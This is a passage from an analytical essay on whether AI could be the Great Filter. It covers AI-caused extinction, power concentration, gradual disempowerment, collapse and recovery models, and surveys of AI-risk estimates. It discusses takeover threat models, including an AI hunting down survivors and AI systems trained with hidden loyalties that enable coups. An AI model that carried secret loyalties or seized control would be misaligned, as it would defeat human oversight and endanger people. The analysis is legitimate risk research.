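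Nuclear war looked the least likely to cause extinction. According to Nielsen, there are enough warheads to destroy every city with more than 100,000 people. The smoke and failed harvests could kill far more people than the explosions. Even so, RAND's researchers thought that a war using the entire world stockpile would probably leave survivors, because humans are numerous and live almost everywhere. Another intelligent species might build more destructive weapons or live in a single region, but nuclear war could be the Great Filter only if that were true of nearly all such species.

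A pathogen could come closer to killing everyone. But one that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, many of them probably in remote places or in communities that had cut themselves off. For humanity to go extinct, a person or an AI system would have to find and kill these survivors.

That requirement weakens the case for a silent filter. RAND researchers concluded that an AI trying to cause human extinction would need control over physical systems and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. An AI that could find and kill the last survivors on a planet without human help would already have much of what it needed to build its own industry and eventually expand. If the disaster also disabled the AI, it could not kill the remaining survivors, and they might rebuild.

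## Concentration of wealth and power

AI could ruin most people's future without killing them, if income and political power passed to the owners of AI systems or to the systems themselves.

Writers on the Great Filter rarely discuss the concentration of wealth and power. Garrett focuses on war and superintelligence, and Bailey worries about AI as a rival species. Bostrom comes closest, but he lists a permanent world dictatorship as only one of several existential risks. Most of the detailed work on the subject comes from economists and AI researchers who were not trying to explain why we see no alien civilizations.

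### How machines could take most of the income

Firms produce things with labour and with capital, which includes machines, buildings and software. Whether more capital mainly enriches workers or owners depends on how easily it can replace labour. A standard formula for total output Y is

Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is capital, H is hours of human work and a is the weight given to capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms switch between the two. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives the example of wages that rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment relative to labour, σ is about 2.

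When capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is

(a / (1−a)) × (K/H)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose labour starts with 60 percent of all income, so the ratio of capital's income to labour's is 40 to 60, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. If σ is 2, the ratio rises tenfold and labour's share falls to 13 percent. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls to a hundredth and labour's share rises to 99 percent.

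| Elasticity σ | Output | Labour's share of income | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as much | 99% | 2.7 times as much |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 60% | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 21 times | 13% | 4.6 times |
| unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 41 times | 1.5% | unchanged |

Pay doesn't fall in any of these cases. With σ at 2, workers earn more than four times as much as before, while the owners' income rises 46-fold. A collapse in labour's share therefore reduces workers' relative power, but makes them poor only if something else goes wrong. For example, rich owners of machines could bid up the prices of land and energy, which the formula leaves out.

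### Was Piketty early?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), think he was wrong about the past but will be right about a world of advanced AI and robots. Until now, extra machines have been of little use without people to run them, so accumulating capital lowered its return and raised wages. A review they cite, covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, strongly supports the view that capital is a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Once robots can do all the work, accumulating capital will no longer limit inequality in this way.

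Ownership is already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans held no shares at all. Private companies, which most people cannot invest in, now hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000, and many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private. If nearly all income came from capital, Trammell and Patel think the income Gini could reach about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

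Albrecht accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income, but he doubts that it will reach 100 percent. That would require either that people have no advantage left in any task, or that capital keeps growing faster than labour forever. Investors only keep adding capital while the return covers its loss of value and pays them for waiting. Fast progress raises the return they need, because existing chips lose value when better ones come out. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and investors want 3 percent on top, the return must stay above 33 percent however much capital there is.

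In the example with σ at 2, the return on capital falls towards 40 percent of its starting level as capital accumulates. To stay above 33 percent a year forever, the return would have to start above 82 percent, unless better technology also made each machine more productive.

They also disagree about the remedy. Trammell and Patel want a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide so that owners cannot avoid it by moving their capital. Albrecht replies that savers could still avoid it by saving less, which would mean fewer machines and lower pay for workers. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat taxing autonomous AI as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much to take from a growing stock, and find that the best tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that people in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated.

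The difference between a labour share of 13 percent and one of zero probably matters little to whether AI is the Great Filter, because workers would have lost most of their bargaining power in either case. How the owners would use their own bargaining power matters more.

### From market power to expendable people

Economic power is still fairly spread out. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Parts of the AI supply chain are much more concentrated. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reports that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, made 92 percent of the world's most advanced processors, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, made the machines that print them.

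Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes a chain of events that could lead from this kind of market power to the ruin of most people. He presents it as an unlikely worst case.

The concentration of wealth and power begins with rivalry between the United States and China. To win, the US government exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, helps pay for their computers, limits competition and protects their secrets. The companies can then borrow cheaply and buy up suppliers and customers. A firm that has dismissed its staff and rebuilt itself around another company's AI is vulnerable to price increases by that company. The AI companies could also cut off a firm, or even a country, from the systems it depends on, with much the same effect as a national strike.

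Next in Carvalho's scenario, the elite stops needing everyone else. Carvalho draws on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that European elites shared wealth and extended the vote partly to prevent unrest that would have disrupted industry. Robots do not strike, and AI surveillance makes revolt harder. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars, pays wages and taxes, and buys what it wants. With good enough robots, it could convert the factory to make robot servants and grow its own food, leaving few transactions to tax. Unlike feudal lords, who depended on stewards, blacksmiths and peasants, this elite would not need other people's labor and might leave the rest of the population to die or worse.

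Finally, people become less capable. Suppose an AI improves from outperforming half of all programmers to outperforming 85 percent. Fewer students then bother to learn programming, so the same AI might outperform 95 percent of the next generation without improving. Firms automate more work, and people lose skills that would have helped them learn others. Carvalho's precedents include the decline of literacy in Europe after the fall of the western Roman Empire and the damage colonialism did to indigenous societies.

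The first step in the chain depends on whether leading AI companies can keep competitors out. Carvalho thought this had become less certain in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that others could copy and run. But cheap AI would not preserve workers' bargaining power, because all employers could afford it, and it might only shift profits to the companies that build popular services on the models.

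The claim about declining skills is weaker. Carvalho himself describes how Go players changed how they played after studying the program that had beaten their champion, and how one of them beat a top program in 2023 by exploiting its weaknesses. People also keep learning skills that machines perform better, though perhaps fewer would if those skills no longer led to a job.

Trammell and Patel offer two reasons to doubt that democracy must fail once labour loses its value. Governments could redistribute more freely, since they would no longer need to reward hard work. And the ability to destroy things can give people power, even if nobody needs them to produce anything. This safeguard is uncomfortable because, in the terms of Sotos's equation, it protects ordinary people by increasing the number of actors who could do great damage. Trammell and Patel hope that people could have enough of this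 power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world.

### Losing power without a takeover

Carvalho's chain has an elite at the top. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government even if no group tried to take it and no AI rebelled.

They argue that these systems serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so companies have to employ people and sell them what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, so they can give less weight to what their citizens want. AI could reduce every state's need for its citizens at the same time.

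Competition discourages companies and countries from keeping people involved. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officers fears falling behind its neighbours. Problems in one system also spread to the others. For example, voters might want laws to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which increases their profits further.

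Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have little influence, while a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, because machines outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains that feed them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, from widespread use of AI to job losses that leave people unable to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

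In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks gradual scenarios leave out the most likely response, that people notice and fight back. In his reading, the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He points out that expectations alone can change events. If enough customers believe their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, people who expect AI to make them powerless might organize, vote, strike or riot long before it could.

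Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to become harder as AI gives governments better surveillance and companies more influence. Early resistance could succeed while employers and armies still need people, but the dangers may look speculative then. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think a smooth loss of human power is less likely, though the alternative he describes includes serious social conflict.

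### Coups with machine soldiers

A small group might also seize power quickly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought. Past coups needed many people to take part or at least stand aside, and any of them could refuse. AI systems could replace those people.

Davidson and his co-authors identify three things that would make a coup easier. A head of state or company could build an AI workforce that obeys only one person. Someone could hide a loyalty inside AI systems during training, so that a country's army ends up using machines that secretly serve somebody else. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check systems for hidden loyalties, and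 share powerful capabilities among several institutions so that each can restrain the others.

A LessWrong reader pointed out that if an AI seized a country and handed it to the person who had given the order, its obedience would be some evidence that its makers had solved the problem of controlling it. But the reader also thought that an attempted coup would make an AI takeover much easier. The plotters would have to trust their AIs to seize power and could not easily use other people to keep those AIs in check, so they might end up without control even if the coup succeeded.

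Hadshar doubts that extreme concentration of power requires a coup. In Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of her view, elections, courts and strikes could formally survive but stop having much effect. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) also predicts that AI may worsen the concentration of wealth and power and leave only a façade of democracy.

### Could a dictatorship last forever?

Dictatorships on Earth end when the ruler dies without a strong successor, the army changes sides, people revolt or a foreign power invades. AI could reduce each of these dangers. A dead ruler's AIs could keep enforcing his instructions, and machine soldiers need not change sides. Carvalho cites research which found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases quell it. A single world government would have no foreign enemies to invade it.

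This makes a very long dictatorship plausible, but such regimes would have to be extremely stable to explain the silent sky. Suppose all of the 100 million civilizations implied by Garrett's figures ended up under rulers who forbade spaceflight, and that these regimes have been in place for 5 billion years on average. For no more than about one of them to have fallen or lifted the ban, each regime's chance of doing either in a given year would have to be below about 1 in 500 quadrillion. Even if that chance were only one in a million, half of the regimes would have fallen or lifted the ban within 700,000 years.

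The rulers would also need a reason not to settle other stars, and the best one is probably the fear that distant colonies would rebel. But a regime could last for billions of years only if its AI stayed loyal for that long, and rulers with AI that reliable could expect it to stay loyal in the colonies too. Fear of rebellion would therefore probably not stop such a regime from expanding.

### Does inequality bring societies down?

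Concentrated power would fit the filter better if it regularly destroyed the societies in which it arose. The best-known model of how that could happen is HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics), which Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay published in 2014. It divides a society into commoners, who work, and elites, who don't. With slightly simplified symbols, its four equations are:

- commoners: dC/dt = (b_C − d_C) × C
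- elites: dE/dt = (b_E − d_E) × E
- nature: dN/dt = g × N × (M − N) − h × C × N
- stored wealth: dW/dt = h × C × N − F_C − F_E

C and E are the numbers of commoners and elites, and b and d are their birth and death rates. N is the stock of natural resources, which regrows at a rate set by g towards a maximum of M. Each commoner turns these resources into wealth at a rate set by h. F_C and F_E are the amounts the two groups consume, and each member of the elite consumes κ times as much as a commoner. When stored wealth runs low, everyone's consumption falls in proportion, and a group's death rate rises once its members no longer have enough to live on.

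In the model by Motesharrei and his co-authors, a society without elites can settle into a steady state, go through cycles of growth and decline, or collapse, depending on how fast it uses up nature. The same is true if some people don't work but everyone consumes equally. When elites consume 10 or 100 times as much as commoners, collapse is much harder to avoid. If people exhaust nature, everyone starves. A society can also collapse while nature survives, because the elites take so much that the commoners die of hunger, and the elites then die because nobody is left to work. Elites notice the shortage last. If they normally consume 100 times as much as commoners, they have enough to live on until their consumption has fallen to a hundredth of its normal level.

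The trouble comes from the elites' continued growth. In the standard runs, each group has a yearly birth rate of 3 percent and, when there is enough food, a death rate of 1 percent, so the elites grow by 2 percent a year even after hunger has stopped the growth of the commoners. If there is one elite for every 10,000 commoners and each elite consumes 100 times as much as a commoner (κ = 100), the elites' total consumption starts at 1 percent of the commoners'. By a rough calculation, the two are equal after about 230 years.

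The collapse therefore depends heavily on an elite that keeps multiplying until it starves. If its members only replaced themselves, this pressure would stop. Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist who studies the collapse of ancient societies, objected that no evidence shows elite consumption caused any of these collapses. After news reports presented the study as NASA's own, the agency said that it had funded some of the research tools but had neither commissioned nor reviewed the study. HANDY shows that inequality could cause a collapse under certain assumptions, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens.

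AI would also remove one of the model's two kinds of collapse. If machines do the work, the term h × C × N becomes h × R × N, where R is the number of robots, and production no longer depends on how many commoners are alive. The elites could let the commoners starve and survive without them. They could still exhaust their planet's resources, but that would give them a reason to look for more elsewhere.

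In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, surveys more than 400 societies over about 5,000 years. He calls societies built on domination "Goliaths" and thinks they arose where rulers could seize a surplus such as grain, control the best weapons and stop people from moving away. In his account, as inequality grew, members of the elite fought one another for status, corruption spread and ordinary people became poorer. That left the society fragile, and a war, an epidemic or a change in climate then caused its collapse. Many ordinary people were better off afterwards. Skeletons suggest, for instance, that people grew taller after Rome fell. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be far worse, because it would be global and most people now depend on industry for food.

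This is better evidence than a model with four equations, but it can't easily show how much inequality contributed. Nearly every large state in history was very unequal, including those that lasted for many centuries, so there are few equal ones for comparison. Many of the long-lasting states also faced the same wars, epidemics and droughts that are supposed to have destroyed the fragile ones.

Some of Kemp's mechanisms would weaken if machines did the work and the fighting. Poor and angry people could do less harm to a ruler with robot soldiers. But members of the elite would still compete with each other, and a few people whom nobody dares to contradict would still make bad decisions. Either could destroy a civilization that has nuclear or biological weapons. Even then, collapse would explain the silence only if survivors almost never rebuilt.

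### Rich, unequal and visible

Of the four conditions for a technological filter, silence is the hardest for concentrated power to meet, because a small elite with machine labour has everything it needs to expand. Its machines can do the work however few people they serve. Carvalho retells a story from a television series about a superintelligent yogurt, which he reads as a fable about elites. The yogurt takes over the United States and uses its power to build a space agency and leave Earth.

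Trammell and Patel think that in an automated world, wealth will gradually pass to those who start out richest, save the most and invest for the fastest long-run growth. They expect land and other natural resources to become scarce only after a long period of growth, when solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world. A civilization run by such people, or by their trusts and AIs, would then have a strong motive to use the resources of other planets. It might go there sooner to avoid tax, since outer space, as Trammell and Patel note, lies outside any country's jurisdiction.

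As a candidate for the Great Filter, gradual disempowerment has the same problem as an AI takeover. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy in which almost all activity goes into vast computing infrastructure and calculations no human understands. Such an economy would have the same reason to expand as Garrett's superintelligence.

An elite could still choose to stay at home. The families Carvalho describes retreat to isolated palaces, and AI might entertain everyone else with virtual worlds. A few thousand owners who wanted only comfort could satisfy every wish on one planet. But among 100 million civilizations, each with many rich families, expansion into space would require only one family with an interest in the stars and the machines to reach them.

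Concentration may not be universal either. Machines that replace workers should have similar economic effects wherever individuals own them and can leave them to their heirs. A species that shared property, or whose members had little wish to dominate one another, might automate all its work without creating an elite. Even on Earth, a government could give every citizen an equal stake in the machines. If that failed here, it still might not fail on nearly every other planet.

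So concentration of wealth and power could end in an existential catastrophe without helping to explain why we see no other civilizations. If a few thousand people owned the Galaxy and everyone else had died or lived in permanent poverty, astronomers elsewhere would still see a thriving civilization.

Concentration of wealth and power could indirectly contribute to a silent disaster. Carvalho expects that governments in a race will drop safety rules that slow down their companies, and plotters in a hurry would have little time to test the AI they were relying on. Concentration could also make war more likely. Trammell and Patel think the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined, and its rivals might prefer to attack before that happens.

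But concentrated power could also reduce some of these risks. Carvalho gives safety as one reason a government might limit competition between AI companies, since companies under competitive pressure take more risks. A ruler with no rivals would not need to race anyone and could keep dangerous biotechnology away from nearly everyone. The danger of war and careless AI development would probably be greatest earlier, while several groups could still become that ruler.

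## Whether a collapsed civilization would recover

A collapse has to be irrecoverable to act as a filter. *Irrecoverable collapse* defines this as a collapse after which neither population nor science, technology and industry ever return to their earlier levels. A civilization that takes 10,000 years to rebuild loses only one millionth of the Galaxy's age. At Garrett's rate of one new civilization every 100 years, that delay would change the outcome for only about 100 of his 100 million civilizations. Nearly all the rest would have had time to rebuild and spread.

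### Many attempts

A civilization that recovers has to face the same dangers again, including AI. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, meaning that the civilization gets through its dangerous period and expands. Let r be the chance that recovery follows a failure. If neither changes from one attempt to the next, the chance of eventual success is

P = s + (1 − s) × r × P

because a civilization either succeeds now, or fails, recovers and is back where it started. Solving for P gives

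P = s / (1 − r(1 − s))

With s at 0.1 and r at 0.9, P is about 53 percent, and a civilization makes 5.3 attempts on average.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (s) | P if nobody recovers | P if 90% of failures lead to recovery | P if 99% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

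By Garrett's figures, P is at most about 1 in 100 million. Since s is never larger than P, the same limit applies to s, and recovery lowers it further. If 90 percent of failures lead to recovery, s can be at most about 1 in a billion.

The value of r depends on how AI causes the failure. An AI that took over and stayed in charge would leave nobody free to rebuild, but some people could probably survive a war or a wrecked power grid.

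### Who would be left

In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to human extinction, within about a generation. Her worst case kills 99.99 percent of people, destroys much of the infrastructure and temporarily changes the climate. She still considers extinction fairly unlikely, because 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the planet.

Her main argument is that scattered groups would all have to fail. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is

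0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 3,000

With 80 groups of 100,000 people, the chance that every group would die out is 45 percent. But this assumes that a group of 100,000 would nearly always fail to leave even one lasting community, which Rodriguez finds hard to believe.

The calculation also assumes that each group survives or dies out independently of the others. That is reasonable for droughts and bad harvests, but not for a disease that keeps circulating or an AI that hunts people down. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000.

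Many survivors would lack the skills to feed themselves. Rodriguez mentions the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped men died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers.

### Knowledge, coal and metal

The philosopher William MacAskill is fairly optimistic about recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to a summary of his chapter on collapse by the video channel A Happier World, the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and Europe's population recovered within two centuries. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb, but Rome took about 1,400 years to pass its ancient peak population.

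If 99 percent of humanity died, 80 million people would remain, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, and they would inherit machines, tools and books. This is a better reason for optimism about recovery than Hiroshima, which is a weak precedent for a global collapse because the rest of Japan was still there to help.

According to *How long until recovery after collapse*, recovery time depends on how far society falls. At worst, survivors would have to repeat three transitions: from hunting and gathering to early farming, then to a pre-industrial society, and finally to industry. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so it would probably begin again. Industrialization began only once, so it is hard to say how likely it would be to happen again. Having an example to copy helps but isn't always enough. Builders went more than a thousand years largely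 without the Roman method of making concrete, even though the Pantheon still stood in Rome.

Coal could be the main obstacle. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* quotes MacAskill as at least 95 percent confident of recovery with today's natural resources, but less than 90 percent confident if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. When s is small, the average number of attempts is about 1 / (1 − r), so using up those fuels would cut the average from at least 20 to fewer than 10.

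Both figures describe a single recovery. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* argues that each new civilization would find it harder to progress, because earlier ones took the easiest fuels and ores. The chance that the k-th civilization gets through its dangerous period is

(1 − a)^(n × f^(k−1))

where a is the yearly risk of collapse, n is the number of years the first civilization needs to get from nuclear weapons to settling other stars, and f is how many times longer each civilization takes than the one before. The table uses two of the essay's middle values, a yearly risk of 0.3 percent and 155 years. It also assumes that every failed civilization recovers.

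| Slowdown per collapse (f) | First civilization succeeds | Second | Third | At least one ever succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 63% | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| 1.4 | 63% | 52% | 39% | 94% |
| 4 | 63% | 16% | 0.06% | 69% |
| 16 | 63% | 0.06% | almost 0% | 63% |

If f is 4 or more, one collapse would remove most of humanity's chance of reaching the stars, so there is strong reason to worry about disasters that kill far fewer than everyone. But depletion only takes away the later attempts, so the last column can't fall below the first civilization's 63 percent. For there to be a filter, that figure would have to be tiny.

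Nobody knows what f is. Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested that later civilizations might have it as easy as ours, because so much refined metal would be left. The essay replies that most of this metal might rust away within about 500 years, so only survivors who rebuilt quickly would benefit. One reader objected that depletion makes it harder to regain today's technology, but not necessarily harder to advance from there. The essay's author conceded the point, and it seems right to me, at least for ores that only modern mines can reach.

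A damaged climate could also delay recovery. Rodriguez expects the cooling after a nuclear war to last a decade at most. Extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. That is short compared with the Galaxy's age, but a small population might not survive it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes was probably below 1 in 87,000. At that upper limit, humanity would have an 89 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years but only a 0.3 percent chance of lasting 500,000. The true risk may be much lower, although a few scattered bands would be easier to wipe out than the populations behind that estimate.

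In his chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield says he thinks an irrecoverable collapse is unlikely but cannot rule it out. He is more concerned that the ethical and political systems dominating a recovered world might be worse than today's. Such a world could be a tragedy but still expand into space.

### Slow and repeated collapse

Civilization could also decline without a single great disaster. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object that research on existential risk concentrates on events that could kill everyone directly. They write risk as a product:

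existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside danger, vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society likely to succumb to it, and exposure is how much the two meet. If all three doubled, the risk would rise eightfold, even if no single change looked alarming.

Liu and colleagues give several examples involving AI. Better surveillance could help stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime and reveal where other countries keep their nuclear weapons. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda might make people so distrustful that governments regulate badly and stop cooperating on other dangers, such as climate change.

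Recovery from a slow collapse might be harder than from a sudden one. A sudden pandemic leaves behind full warehouses and working machines, whereas a society in long decline uses them up. If it lost 1 percent of its productive capacity every year, it would have 37 percent left after a century and less than 1 percent after 500 years. But a slow decline also gives people time to change course, and some regions would presumably decline more slowly than others. To be the Great Filter, slow decline would have to occur in every region of nearly every inhabited planet and never reverse.

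*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulated repeated collapses in ten possible futures, each lasting 1,000 years. A civilization uses up its resources at a fixed rate and collapses when they run out or when a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for some years and starts again with part of its original resources. In the future with the most downtime, the original resources last about 240 years. After that, each collapse is followed by about 100 dormant years and then 24 active ones. That civilization is active for 38 percent of the 1,000 years.

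Blanco and colleagues suggest that such interruptions could help explain why we detect no other civilizations, but the effect is small. If civilizations are active 38 percent of the time, the number we could detect falls by a factor of 2.6. If they cycled forever between 24 active years and 100 dormant ones, it would fall by a factor of about five. A Great Filter has to account for a reduction of many factors of ten.

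The simulation also cannot be used to test whether civilizations recover, because it assumes that they always do. Its settings are also assumed rather than measured. Its more useful result is that the rate of resource use and the share of resources available after a collapse usually mattered most, and that small changes in either could sometimes make a large difference. Seed vaults and stores of practical knowledge might therefore be worth having.

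Later attempts might also be safer than earlier ones. Blanco and colleagues cite Toby Ord's argument in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity's present exposure to catastrophe is unusual in its history and that policy can reduce it. Survivors who knew AI had ruined their ancestors' civilization would have good reason to adopt such policies, though after a few thousand years people might take the warning for a myth.

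### Civilizations that stay small

A civilization could also survive indefinitely without growing enough for anyone to notice. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that nobody has filled the Galaxy because exponential or similarly fast growth cannot last. Earth is finite and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so resource use on Earth cannot grow forever. A civilization that grew too fast might settle many stars before it collapsed, leaving what they call a "graveyard civilization".

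They point out that some human societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have not expanded exponentially. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) goes further and infers that any viable alien society would keep its economy steady or shrink it. Civilizations would then be invisible to us because they had destroyed themselves early or were occupied with looking after their planets and did nothing conspicuous. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), a related study, describes ten possible futures, none of which involves rapid, energy-intensive expansion.

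Growth on one planet is limited, which gives a civilization a reason to leave. Haqq-Misra and Baum grant that exponential growth might be safe until a civilization has settled its whole solar system. By then it could have the means to reach other stars.

Filling the Galaxy does not require exponential growth either. Suppose each colony waits 100,000 years and then sends a ship to a star five light-years farther out, at 1 percent of the speed of light. The frontier would cross 100,000 light-years in about 2 billion years, while the settled area would grow only with the square of time. The sustainability solution would work only if almost every civilization stopped expanding completely or all of its colonies collapsed. Colonies light-years apart would be unlikely to run out of resources at the same time.

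This explanation does not require AI either. If resource limits keep civilizations small, they would do so whether or not anyone built a superintelligence.

### Another intelligent species

If humanity died out, another species on Earth might eventually build a civilization. Blanco and colleagues mention a proposed "reappearance factor" for planets where this happens several times. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* puts Earth's remaining habitable time at about 600 million years, roughly as long as animals have existed. New coal deposits could form in that time, so the next species would not necessarily face the shortages we left.

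No one knows how long evolution would take to produce another technical species. If other apes survived, it might take only a few million years, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about that long ago. But dinosaurs lived for more than 160 million years and, as far as anyone knows, never developed technology. If a technical species appeared every 100 million years on average, Earth could expect about six more. With seven civilizations per planet instead of one, the filter would have to stop 700 million in Garrett's galaxy. An AI could prevent any of this if it remained in control of the planet, but not if it was destroyed along with its makers.

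If most of the Great Filter lies ahead of us, intelligence should return fairly often after a technical species dies out. Such a filter requires that technical species arise easily. They should arise even more easily on a planet that has already had one, because life, complex cells and animals would not have to originate again. If the remaining steps are so difficult that Earth would never repeat them, few other planets can have completed them, and there are far fewer civilizations whose absence AI could explain.

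## How likely researchers think an AI catastrophe is

A Great Filter would have to stop all but about one of the 100 million civilizations that Garrett's figures imply. Researchers mostly put the danger from AI on Earth between a fraction of 1 percent and about 50 percent, but they define that danger differently. Some count only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human control or disasters that kill a million people.

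One of these outcomes need not lead to another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that civilization could collapse and leave survivors. People could also permanently lose control of their future without dying. The period an estimate covers matters too, since a species can survive one century and die out in the next.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group whose surveys Katja Grace has led since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked, without setting a date, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures,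 which raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate had doubled to 10 percent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

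Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely as everyone else, the true share giving at least a 10 percent chance would be about 34 percent instead of 51. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says such surveys may also overrepresent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that critics underrate the survey's robustness, though she thinks her terse write-up of the 2022 round may be partly to blame.

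Question wording is a bigger problem. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole 56-year gap. Answers about extinction, which is even further from anyone's experience, may depend just as much on wording.

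Researchers can give a frightening probability of catastrophe and still worry more about other risks. In the same survey, 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely.

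Some current and former employees of leading AI companies give much higher figures. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which leaves about four years instead of ten. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

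Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and admits that the sample is unrepresentative. Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50 percent when the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question.

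*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their median answer was 10 percent. The models' training data presumably included text about surveys like this one, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

### Superforecasters and specialists

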